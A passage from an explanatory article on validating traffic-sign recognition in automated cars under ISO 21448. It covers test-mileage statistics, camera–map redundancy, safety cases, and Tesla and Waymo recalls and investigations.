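- The probabilities may depend on each other. Lorries that hide stop signs may be most common at busy junctions. If there is crossing traffic at 1 in 20 missed signs, instead of 1 in 100, the car may miss only one sign in 5 million, and the test takes 1.5 million hours.
- The probabilities may depend on the car. A navigation system that prefers side streets changes both the number of stop signs and the amount of crossing traffic, so figures from another model may not apply.
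- Different behaviours can cause the same harm. A car that recognises the sign but stops too late can also cause a collision, and the two rates together have to stay within the limit.

One proposal is to add up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. This is more accurate, but each probability then needs its own evidence.

### When the assumptions fail

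The test result applies only to roads like those in the test. Suppose a car misses 1 in 10 million clearly visible stop signs and 1 in 20,000 partly hidden ones. If 1% of signs are partly hidden, it misses about 0.6 signs in a million, which is within the limit. At 7%, the share of obscured speed signs in Queensland, it would miss about 3.6 in a million. A car could therefore pass the test on well-kept roads and exceed the limit on others.

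The same problem arises between weather conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar, reports that none of the earlier research it reviews examines whether a system that meets a performance target in one condition also meets it in another.

Test drivers could choose routes with many hidden signs and then correct the results for how common such signs really are. This technique, called importance sampling, is often used in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of it in road testing, where the correction would have to account for every difference between routes.

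Independence between passes is just as important. A test fleet based in one city might pass 3,000 different stop signs 1,000 times each, for a total of 3 million passes. If the car either always reads a given sign or always misses it, the repeats add no information, and a perfect result supports a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. In practice, repeat passes add some information because light and traffic vary, but less than the same number of independent passes would. Independence also fails if someone deliberately alters signs to deceive the car.

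The formula also assumes that the car does not change during the test. In the driverless example, the test takes a year with 100 cars, and a manufacturer may want to update the software long before then. Engineers can replay recorded images through the new version, and this works well for sign recognition as long as the car would have driven the same way. A new camera or mounting position changes the images, so Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the manufacturer needs a new road test in that case.

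Finally, testers have to notice every miss. If a hedge hides a stop sign from both the car and the test driver, the miss won't be logged, so a reliable test needs an independent record of where the signs are.

### Scenarios nobody has seen

The aim of Clause 11 is for the likelihood of encountering an unknown hazardous scenario to be "sufficiently small", as quoted in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this residual risk but sets no limit on the number or probability of such scenarios.

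A long test without a miss provides some evidence, since unknown conditions would cause misses too. Statisticians can also estimate the probability of meeting something new from how often rare things have turned up so far. The Good–Turing method does this with a simple ratio:

P(new type) ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

Suppose testers record a million stop signs and sort them into types by condition, such as "half covered, at dusk". If 40 types appear exactly once, the probability that the next sign is of a new type is about 40 in a million. The car is allowed to miss only one sign in a million, so even if it never missed a familiar type, it would have to recognise at least 39 out of 40 signs of new types.

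*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions that a machine learning system has encountered too rarely to establish its reliability. This is useful because one correct reading at dusk is weak evidence that the system reads signs reliably at dusk. Both estimates depend on how finely the testers divide the conditions, since finer divisions produce more conditions that appear only once.

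Even a good estimate may not help developers reduce the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many rare triggering events, finding enough of them may cost too much. For example, if 1,000 conditions each occurred at one stop sign in a billion and always made the car miss it, together they would produce the entire allowed rate of one miss in a million. A test with 3 million signs would reveal about three of these conditions, and fixing those would reduce the risk by only 0.3%.

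### Reaching rates that road tests cannot show

Many researchers argue that road testing alone cannot prove such low rates. Putze and colleagues say that proving them directly by mileage is infeasible for automated driving. Werling and colleagues describe an "approval trap", in which a company builds the car and then needs a large fleet and many years to show that it is safe. The 103 years in the stop-sign example illustrate this problem.

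The usual reply is to divide the claim into parts that are easier to test. One way is to count missed signs instead of dangerous misses. Another is to measure separately how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the car fails when it does. Suppose a survey shows, with 97.5% confidence, that no more than 1% of stop signs are partly hidden, and the developers allow these signs to account for half of all permitted misses. The car is then allowed to miss at most one partly hidden sign in 20,000. To show this with 97.5% confidence, it has to read about 74,000 of them without a miss. The two results together have a confidence of at least 95%, because their chances of error add up to no more than 5%.

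This reduces the driving needed only if testers can find hidden signs faster than they would in normal traffic. On ordinary routes, they would have to pass more than 7 million stop signs to encounter 74,000 hidden ones. They could seek out hidden signs or cover signs on a test track, but they would then have to show that the signs they tested resembled the hidden signs on real roads.

Evaluating each part of a system separately can reduce the amount of test data needed even further. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, respectively. Werling and colleagues calculate from this that the combined system fails in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without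 a failure, or 100 times as much data. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, which 1,000 encounters are too few to prove.

Simulation lets developers test rare situations as often as necessary. They list the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how often each occurs, simulate the car's response and add up the expected harm. The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. For sign recognition, the simulation would have to reproduce details such as glare on a dirty windscreen or the flicker of LEDs. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. They consider current models of sensors and surroundings insufficient for that, and they found no agreed threshold for how many scenarios are enough.

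One of those approaches, extreme value analysis, gets more information from the same driving by measuring how close the car comes to failing. In studies of ordinary driving, it gave collision rates consistent with accident statistics and needed far less driving than a test that counts only collisions. For stop signs, testers could record the distance at which the car recognises each one, which had to be at least 19 metres in the earlier example at 50 km/h. If most distances are well above that minimum and very short ones become steadily rarer, a statistical model can estimate how often the car would recognise a sign too late, even if this never happened in the test. The estimate would not cover signs that are completely hidden or missing from the developers' list, because the car does not recognise those at any distance.

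## Design measures and what a second source of information is worth

If a car's response to a triggering condition is not acceptable, developers have to change the function under Clause 8 and then repeat the analysis. The headings of the 2022 edition list four kinds of measure: system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority, and addressing foreseeable misuse. Only the headings are public, so the details here come from the 2019 text in BSI's edition, which groups the measures similarly. Under that text, developers also estimate how each measure affects the function. For signs, most measures make the function available less often or require more of the driver.

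### Improving the system

If a camera confuses 3 and 8 in low sun, developers can move it, replace it with one less affected by glare, retrain the classifier or add a different kind of sensor. They can also have the software detect when the sun is blinding the camera and then issue a warning or reduce the function.

A better camera mainly adds cost. Software that rejects doubtful readings also reduces availability, because it leaves the car with no reading for some signs it would otherwise have misread. In the Fraunhofer test described earlier, a car that accepted only the most reliable group of readings would have had no usable reading in about a third of cases.

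Becker and colleagues propose confidence thresholds of this kind for lane detection in their Level 3 motorway system. As an example, they suggest that the car start to hand over control when confidence stays below 98% for more than one second. They leave nearly all the actual thresholds "TBD", because the right values depend on the system.

### Restricting the function

The 2019 text describes restrictions of increasing severity. Developers can switch off part of the function in specific situations, limit how strongly it may act, or limit the whole function. In one of its examples, the afternoon sun blinds a camera and the car continues with restricted authority, using radar and other sensors. Radar cannot read a speed limit, so a sign function needs a different restriction. For example, the car could still slow down automatically for a lower limit but require the driver to confirm any increase.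 This would prevent the jump from 30 to 80, but the driver would have to press a button at every genuine increase.

Developers can also exclude situations such as roadworks from the operational design domain (ODD). The car then has to recognise that it is entering roadworks, often from a temporary sign. If the camera misses that sign, both the function and the restriction meant to protect it fail.

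A driver who is left to observe the restriction may not be able to tell when it applies. Becker and colleagues give the example of a system that may operate in reversible lanes only if a suitable barrier separates them from oncoming traffic. The driver may not know which barriers are suitable, so the car has to check.

### Handing control to the driver

A handover must itself be controllable and must not add to the driver's risk. This is difficult for a single sign. At 120 km/h, a car covers 333 metres in ten seconds, so a driver who needs that long to take over has to receive the request well before most cameras can read the sign.

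Becker and colleagues list several ways a handover can go wrong. The car may return control to a driver who is not paying attention, or in a situation that leaves too little time to react. It may also delay the request on the prediction that conditions will improve, which is a particular risk with signs because the next one may be free of snow.

Handover also requires the car to notice that something is wrong. In the motorway planner analysed by Conrad and Schildbach, the car hands over to the driver at Levels 1 to 3, or moves to a safe state at Levels 4 and 5, if the flow of information to the planner is no longer guaranteed. A misread sign does not interrupt that flow, so it triggers neither response.

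### Preventing misuse

Measures against misuse include a clearer manual, better displays, and monitoring that warns a driver who lets go of the wheel. Developers can also have the car check its location before offering a motorway function, to stop drivers using it in a town with stop signs.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* recommends that such a check err on the side of refusing. Fewer drivers will then use the function on the wrong road, but the car will also refuse it on some suitable roads. Warnings take up drivers' attention, and drivers may start to ignore them if many are unnecessary.

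### Comparing the camera with a map

Comparing the camera's reading with a map is a system modification that could catch errors neither the camera nor the driver would detect. It can change a weakness in sign recognition from a single-point insufficiency into a multiple-point one, provided the car's rules allow map data to block a wrong reading.

Using a map adds the map's own insufficiencies to the analysis. ISO includes maps and messages from infrastructure in the evaluation whenever they can affect safety, and Annex D gives guidance on both. In the 2021 draft, the section on maps was only about two pages long.

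Infrastructure messages could fill one of the map's main gaps: a transmitter at a construction site could send the temporary limit directly to passing cars. Glare would not affect the message, but if the same crew programs the transmitter and puts up the signs, one mistake could make both wrong.

Annex C.6.3.3 of the standard allows developers to reduce testing when a car has redundant channels. According to Betschinske and colleagues, each channel must be able to perform the task by itself, and the car must stay safe as long as one of them works. Developers can then derive a separate test target for each channel, but only if the channels share no way of failing or the statistical model accounts for the dependence. Betschinske and colleagues add that a fully independent second channel is rarely economical for a function as complex as emergency braking, so the method mostly suits subfunctions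 such as determining the speed limit.

### Causes of error that both sources share

Some conditions can make both a camera and a map wrong, even though one depends on light and the other on a database.

| Condition | Camera | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Misses the temporary sign or reads a permanent one that should have been covered | Still contains the permanent limit |
| Exit lane or parallel road | Reads a sign meant for other traffic | Places the car on the wrong road |
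| Unusual type of sign | Has no matching type on its list | Has no way to record the rule |
| Map compiled from camera readings | Misreads a particular design | Contains the same misreading from earlier cars |

*Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes an instance of the exit-lane problem encountered on the road. The test car had taken an exit with a limit of 50. The camera read an 80 sign for the main road on the car's left, and the navigation system, which had matched the car to the wrong road, also reported 80. No method of weighing the two sources could have produced the right limit, because both gave 80.

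The researchers added a third source, a program that detects lane changes from the road markings. Once the car had moved into an exit lane, the system accepted only lower limits and ignored the 80. It used the map only if the current limit was old and no nearby road had a different one. The prototype handled several such situations correctly, but the paper does not report how often the combined system was wrong.

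Different sensors do not guarantee independence either. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that software combining sensors often assumes that they degrade independently. This is reasonable when the sun blinds a camera and leaves the radar unaffected, but not for a calibration error, which can shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested neural networks on views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concluded that independence cannot be assumed even when networks receive different data. The paper cautions that this result does not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

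*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) distinguishes redundancy from independence. Sensors with overlapping views are redundant, but they are not independent if the software needs all of them to build its picture of the road. By this standard, a map is not an independent check on sign readings if the car uses it to decide which signs to read.

### A calculation with roadworks

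Even a rare shared condition can have a large effect. In this example, all the numbers are invented, and the camera and the map make errors independently within each type of road.

| | Share of signs | Camera wrong | Map wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 98% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 0.035% |
| Roadworks | 2% | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| All signs | 100% | 0.98% | 5.02% | 0.094% |

The last figure is the average of the two groups, weighted by their share of signs:

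0.98 × 0.009 × 0.039 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.00094

An analyst who knew only the overall error rates might multiply them:

0.00982 × 0.05022 ≈ 0.00049

This gives 0.049%, about half the true rate. The multiplication spreads the errors evenly over all roads, when in fact both sources do worst in the same places. If *w* is the share of signs in roadworks, the calculation leaves out

w(1 − w) × (difference in camera error) × (difference in map error)

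which is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.041 × 0.561, or about 0.00045. The missing term would be zero if either source were equally reliable on both types of road. Roadworks hold 2% of the signs but account for 64% of the double errors.

Real roads have many such conditions, some of them unknown. Betschinske and colleagues describe a beta-binomial model for this problem, in which the probability of error varies from one situation to the next. A cruder approach is to multiply the result by a safety factor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which ISO 21448 lists in its bibliography, assumes that two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as independent ones would. In the roadworks example, *c* would have to be at least 1.92. The factor is useful only if developers can justify its value, which again requires data on how often both sources fail together.

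By the same calculation, halving the map's error rate on ordinary roads would reduce double errors by only 18%. Asking the driver to confirm every limit in roadworks would address 64% of them, provided the car recognises the roadworks.

When the camera and the map are both wrong, the car fails to detect the error only if they agree. Suppose they agree in one in ten such cases on ordinary roads, where the two errors usually have unrelated causes, and in half of such cases in roadworks, where a camera that misses the temporary sign may keep the old limit that is still in the map. The car then fails to detect the error at about 0.033% of signs, and nine in ten of these are in roadworks.

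### When the sources disagree

In this example, the camera and the map disagree at about 5.9% of signs, so the value of comparing them depends mostly on what the car does in those cases.

| Rule | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use the camera | The limit is wrong at 0.98% of signs, as it would be without a map | The map prevents no misreadings |
| Use the map | The limit is wrong at 5.02% of signs | The car ignores most temporary limits |
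| Use the lower limit | The limit is too high only if both sources are too high | The car often drives too slowly |
| Ask the driver | Undetected errors remain at 0.033% of signs | The driver gets about three requests per 50 signs |

Using the lower limit, though seemingly cautious, would slow the car to 60 in the earlier exit-lane example even if the map correctly said 120. A rule for disagreement therefore has to cover how the car changes speed as well as which limit it uses. Using the lower limit also fails to protect the car if both sources are too high. If the real limit is 50 and the sources give 80 and 100, the car would still adopt 80.

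Asking the driver leaves the fewest undetected errors, but it isn't possible at Level 4, where there is no driver. When the camera and map disagreed, the camera was right and the map was out of date more than four times out of five, so drivers might soon learn to confirm the camera's reading without looking at the sign.

The map's error rate also rises as its survey ages. If 4% of speed limits change each year, a map based on a year-old survey is wrong at about 4% of signs, and one based on a three-month-old survey at about 1%. An analyst who claims credit for the map therefore has to state how old it may be and what happens when it exceeds that age. Becker and colleagues suggest checking the map version whenever the car starts. If the system has not verified the map for a certain number of days, which they do not specify, the car drops to Level 2 and tells the driver. A version check shows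 only that the car has the latest release, which may be based on an old survey.

### Published claims for a second source

No manufacturer appears to have published a SOTIF analysis that quantifies the benefit of comparing sign readings with a map. The closest published examples concern other functions.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* gives the example of a hands-off driving function to which Qualcomm engineers added different kinds of sensors to confirm the car's location. They did not estimate the risk that remained after the change or show that the sensors would fail for different reasons. The example justifies adding a second source of information, but not relaxing a test target because of it.

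Werling and colleagues at BMW do claim a numerical benefit: in their pedestrian example, the required data fell by a factor of 100. They assume independence because the camera, lidar and radar use different technologies, but they limit this assumption to a "first analysis". Their framework analyses dependent performance in a separate step, and they warn that the numbers in their examples are not realistic.

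Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that blinds two of the three sensors at once. The system would then miss about 11 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters instead of 1.1. A sample of 1,000 encounters, as in the example, would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a condition. Developers therefore have to look for shared causes separately, for instance by testing the camera and the map together in roadworks.

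## How manufacturers argue that the remaining risk is acceptable

Better cameras, maps and attentive drivers reduce misread signs but never eliminate them, so a manufacturer has to decide whether to release a car that will still make some errors. Clause 12 of ISO 21448 covers this decision. Judging by the headings of ISO's 2021 draft, the clause is about three pages long and deals with release criteria and evaluation methods.

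An annex to the draft also gives about 19 pages of examples showing how to set out the argument for release. The examples use goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that connects a claim to its sub-claims and the evidence for them. The result is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A safety case for stop signs

The table outlines a safety case for the driverless car in the earlier example, which may miss at most one stop sign in a million. The safety case's top claim is that misread and unread stop signs pose no unreasonable risk while the car carries passengers in one city.

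| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car copes with known difficult conditions | It read 74,000 partly hidden signs without a miss | The hidden signs in the test resemble those in the city |
| Unknown conditions are rare enough | It passed 3 million stop signs without a miss | The passes were independent, and testers would have noticed a miss |
| The car stays within its operational design domain (ODD) | It turned back at every road closure on a test route | It can recognise other kinds of closure too |
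| Software updates do not make it worse | Engineers replay recorded images through each new version | The update does not change how the car drives |
| The company will find and correct new errors | A team compares the cars' readings with a list of the city's signs | The list is complete and up to date |

A reviewer should spend most of the review on the last column. If the testers hid signs behind cardboard, for example, the 74,000 readings may be weak evidence of how well the system reads signs behind leaves moving in the wind.

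Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, has published the outline of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five claims below it say that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. An outsider can check the outline's logic but needs the evidence to judge whether the vehicles read signs well enough.

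A company may also have considerable freedom to decide what its safety case must prove. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen point out that under UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, the safety case itself defines what level of risk is acceptable. A company could meet its own definition and still disagree with a regulator about whether the risk is acceptable.

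### The driver remains responsible

For cars up to Level 2, a manufacturer can argue that the driver is responsible for obeying signs and will correct the car's mistakes, so a misread sign is an inconvenience. Warnings to drivers, such as Kia's list of conditions that limit its speed assistance, support this argument. Drivers can learn from such a list when to be careful, but not which sign the car has just misread, so they still have to compare every displayed limit with the sign itself.

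If a manufacturer relies on drivers to correct misread signs, the remaining risk depends on the share of errors they catch. A car that adjusts its speed to the displayed limit might pass ten changes of limit an hour. At the error rates Thatcham measured in Britain, a BMW i5 would then adopt about one wrong limit an hour and an MG ZS about two and a half. If drivers correct nine errors in ten, one goes uncorrected every ten hours in the BMW and every four hours in the MG. But people may pay less attention to a system that is usually right. If the BMW's driver corrected only seven errors in ten while the MG's driver still corrected nine, more errors would go uncorrected in the BMW. These catch rates are invented, and the manufacturer would have to measure the real ones.

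US regulators have not accepted that the driver's responsibility is enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. In February 2023, Tesla had to recall about 363,000 cars and change their Full Self-Driving Beta software, even though it is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise constantly. The cars could enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping completely, and could fail to respond adequately to changes in posted speed limits.

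Koopman and Widen describe an investigation by the road safety agency NHTSA into at least 14 collisions between Teslas and emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall addressed a pattern in which the cars let drivers use the driver-assistance system on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. Koopman and Widen note that the recall did not identify a specific error that engineers could reproduce. Similarly, a pattern of uncorrected sign errors could lead to a recall even if no single error looked like a defect.

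In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or entered opposing lanes. These reports mostly concern traffic lights and lane choice, so they provide little evidence about how well the cars read signs.

The argument that the driver will correct a misread sign can support a sub-claim if evidence shows that drivers notice each type of error in time. It works better for a speed limit read as 10 km/h too high than for a missed stop sign, where the driver has only a second or two to react. Manufacturers cannot use it at Level 4, where the system does not rely on a driver to intervene.

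### Finding and correcting errors in use

Clause 13 covers the period after release. The draft's headings refer to "objects of observation" and to a process for evaluating and resolving issues. A manufacturer would decide what to monitor, judge whether an incident reveals an unacceptable risk, and then change the function or restrict its use.

A large fleet collects evidence far faster than test cars can. The US robotaxi company Waymo has 4,488 driverless vehicles. If each passed ten stop signs an hour for 12 hours a day, the fleet would pass about 540,000 a day. It would reach 3 million in less than six days, while the 100-car test fleet in the earlier example would need about a year.

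These errors are hard to notice because a car that misses a stop sign records an ordinary junction. The company has to learn of the miss from another source, such as a map, another car that read the same sign, a police citation or a complaint. In cars with drivers, sudden braking by the driver can also suggest a missed sign, although it may have many other causes.

#### Stopped school buses

Waymo's monitoring found the error that led to its school bus recall. American school buses have a stop arm, a small stop sign that folds out from the side while children get on and off. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect report that Waymo had to file with NHTSA, its cars slowed or stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but then set off again too early.

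A feature that keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles caused the behaviour. It had not done so until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on. A test of the sign recogniser would not have revealed the fault, because the cars had responded to the signal before driving on. The fault also shows why a safety case has to cover updates to the whole car, since a change to one part of the software made an older part dangerous.

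On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring identified what turned out to be the first event of its kind. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had a correction by 17 November, eight weeks after that event. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. The Austin school district kept its own count and, according to The Robot Report, recorded 19 illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car.

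Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. In November 2026, the agency began to examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The correction may still have helped, even though most of the incidents came after it. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period afterwards may have lasted up to a year. If 40% of the incidents fell in the first two months and 60% in the following twelve, the monthly rate would have dropped by three quarters. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because the total is hidden in the public filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After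 the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo also says its cars have received no citations for this since March. Even so, the later incidents mean that either the correction was incomplete or the cars had another weakness.

#### Closed freeway lanes

The second case concerns roadworks, where Waymo attributes some of the errors to unread signs. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six events in Phoenix in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The first happened on 11 April 2026 and the other five on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began its review on 20 April, so the first event did not lead to a restriction in time to prevent the others.

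Road crews had planned these closures, so with a current list of closures the cars could in principle have avoided the ramps even though they had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving and introduced measures to help its cars identify closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says this happened because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The cars may have missed the closure, or detected it and entered anyway. Better recognition would fix only the first problem.

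As a remedy, Waymo installed software in June that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may already be in one. It also improved its remote staff's ability to help a car that has entered a closure. The first version of the filing, which Waymo submitted on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms.

Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It issued a new recall but was still developing a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls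 Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now, the safeguard is to restrict the function, which does not depend on the cars recognising anything.

Waymo issued another recall at the same time, after one of its cars had a collision. The car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction until something briefly hid the officer. A similar error could occur when a lorry hides a stop sign that a car has already detected, so the car has to retain the instruction while the sign is hidden.

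#### What the cases show about signs

The table separates these cases by what the public record establishes about how the vehicles read signs. It includes an older Tesla recall, from 2022, over software designed to let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

| Case | Sign or signal | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, rolling stops, 2022 | Stop signs | Read and not obeyed, by design |
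| Tesla, recall of February 2023 | Stop signs and speed limits | Not stated |
| Tesla, investigation from October 2025 | Mostly traffic lights and lane choice | Not established |
| Waymo, school buses before the correction | Stop arms and flashing lights | Read and not obeyed |
| Waymo, school buses after the correction | Stop arms and flashing lights | Not stated |
| Waymo, Phoenix, April 2026 | Ramp closure signs | Unread |
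| Waymo, Bay Area, May 2026 | Cones around closed lanes | Either unrecognised or not obeyed |
| Waymo, freeways, October and November 2026 | Closed lanes | Not stated |

None of these records establishes that a car gave a sign the wrong meaning. This may be because such errors are rare in these cars, because they seldom lead to a recall, or because the companies do not disclose them. Public filings describe what the car did but often leave out the output of its sign recogniser, so they are of limited use for checking the assumptions in another manufacturer's safety case.

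#### Why later correction cannot justify release

Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 21448 allows for improvement as new hazards emerge, but presumes that the risk is already reasonable when the car first goes on the road. Even perfect monitoring would therefore not by itself justify releasing a car, and a company that releases one with an unacceptable error rate cannot meet the standard by promising to fix it later.

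Koopman and Widen consider UL 4600 more realistic because it allows for considerable uncertainty at release. It requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that help show whether the safety case still holds in use. One for signs could be how often a car passes a known stop sign without detecting it. This would give warning long before a collision, whereas citations come only after somebody has noticed the car breaking the law.

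### Rare and mild errors

A manufacturer might instead accept the remaining errors because they are rare and seldom hurt anyone. This is the most direct argument under ISO 21448, since its acceptance criteria are often rates of hazardous behaviour. But an error that is rare for one car can be frequent across a fleet. At the permitted rate of one miss in a million, the fleet of 4,488 cars would miss a stop sign about every two days. If one junction in a hundred had crossing traffic, a dangerous miss would occur about every six months.

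The average rate also hides how errors cluster. Of the 13 freeway events that Waymo dates in its filing for April and May 2026, 12 happened on two days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the first error can signal that many more will follow within hours. A company that calculates risk as if every car failed independently will underestimate the chance of several failures in one place.

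Clustering can also make errors easier to contain. Koopman and Widen suggest, as an example of a safety rule, that a robotaxi avoid a road where an earlier one has got stuck. The same approach could work for signs. When one car enters a closed ramp, the company could immediately direct the others elsewhere, but it would have to detect the first entry within minutes rather than in a review several days later.

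Whether errors are mild is harder to judge from a short record. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. If each entry had the same independent chance of a collision, 11 without one would still be consistent with a chance of about 24% per entry, at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

The true chance may be much lower, but 11 incidents are too few to show that. They are even weaker evidence if several cars entered the same closure, because the workers and machines would have been in similar positions each time.

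California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" without waiting for an injury, because cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were present. Under ISO 21448, the severity rating for a missed closure sign must likewise reflect how badly a road worker could be hurt, even if every car so far has driven through an empty lane.

Errors that are both rare and mild need little further argument. Rarity alone is not enough, because many rare conditions can together add up to the whole permitted error rate, as in the earlier example of 1,000 such conditions. Koopman and Widen warn that a substantial risk from such conditions may remain after release.

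### Safer on balance than human drivers

The most ambitious argument is that the car as a whole causes less harm than human drivers, even if it misreads some signs. This is the principle of positive risk balance described earlier, and Waymo has the largest published record to support it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's comparison with human drivers for more than 270 million driverless miles (435 million km) up to June 2026.

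| Type of crash | Difference from comparable human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |

An independent study also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. The 68% figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's own percentage, which covers only crashes with injuries.

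This is strong evidence about crashes in general, but it does not include a separate figure for signs. Suppose that failures to obey signs cause 2% of human drivers' injury crashes. Over a distance in which human drivers have 100 injury crashes, two would involve signs, and Waymo's cars would have 18 injury crashes in total. Six of those 18 could involve signs, three times the human number, and the cars would still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Since all 18 could involve signs, the total rules out only a sign-related crash rate more than nine times the human one.

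Looking at sign crashes separately would not help much with the smaller dataset. At the rates in the independent study, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203. If 2% of the human crashes involved signs, human drivers would have had about four sign crashes. Cars that handled signs only as well as people do would have one such crash or none about 9% of the time, so even a result that good could be luck.

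Crash comparisons also omit errors that happened not to cause a crash. None of the school-bus events in Waymo's 2025 filing or the freeway entries of October and November led to a collision. For sign reading, a manufacturer could instead compare how often its cars and human drivers fail to stop at the same stop signs. That would give many more events to count, and the count would not depend on whether anyone was crossing.

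The record may also come from cars that differ from those on the road today. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from the accumulated miles. The behaviour that led to the school-bus recall, for example, first appeared with one release, so hundreds of millions of safe miles with other versions could not have revealed it.

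### Harm that an average can hide

Koopman and Widen object to treating the balance of risk as sufficient, even when the figures are right. In one of their hypothetical cases, a technology halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. In a town with 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians, it would leave 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians.

For traffic signs, the equivalent would be a car that reads nearly all signs better than people do but often misses those at school crossings. Fewer mistakes elsewhere would not make up for the risk to children at those crossings. Risk can also vary by neighborhood. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department occurred near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They acknowledge that the district also has among the most emergency calls in the country, so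 the number alone does not show that the cars drove worse there.

Their second objection concerns negligence. A car might roll through stop signs whenever it classifies the junction as clear, and a study might find that this prevents rear-end collisions. Koopman and Widen argue that people would still see the car as an unreasonable risk because its makers had automated a violation of the law. If it then hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the company could face a claim for negligent driving despite good average results, because the car should have stopped.

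They also argue that a pattern of errors matters even if each error is minor. NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or fault it can link to a pattern of losses, and historically it has not weighed these against the vehicle's overall record. A manufacturer that relied only on that overall record could therefore face a recall over errors on a single type of sign.

Defenders of the risk-balance argument first reply that rejecting a safer car also harms people, because human drivers run stop signs too. Koopman and Widen concede that people make every kind of mistake on their list. If a driverless car prevents most serious injuries, keeping it off the road until it reads every sign would allow those injuries. This is a good reply to a demand for perfection, but it is weaker when the company can restrict the car, as Waymo did by keeping it off freeways, and retain most of the benefit.

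Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, so they do not appear to have improved the average at the expense of people on foot. This partly addresses the objection about groups, but the figure does not separate out children at bus stops or road workers, for whom the relevant signs matter most. More detailed comparisons would help, although small groups, like crashes involving misread signs, soon provide too few events to measure.

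ISO 21448 does not rely only on an average, because it also has a requirement about known scenarios and specific road users. The objection is therefore stronger against companies that advertise a crash comparison than against those that follow the whole standard. It still identifies a gap in the standard's definition of harm, which covers only injury to people. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may endanger someone without hitting anything.

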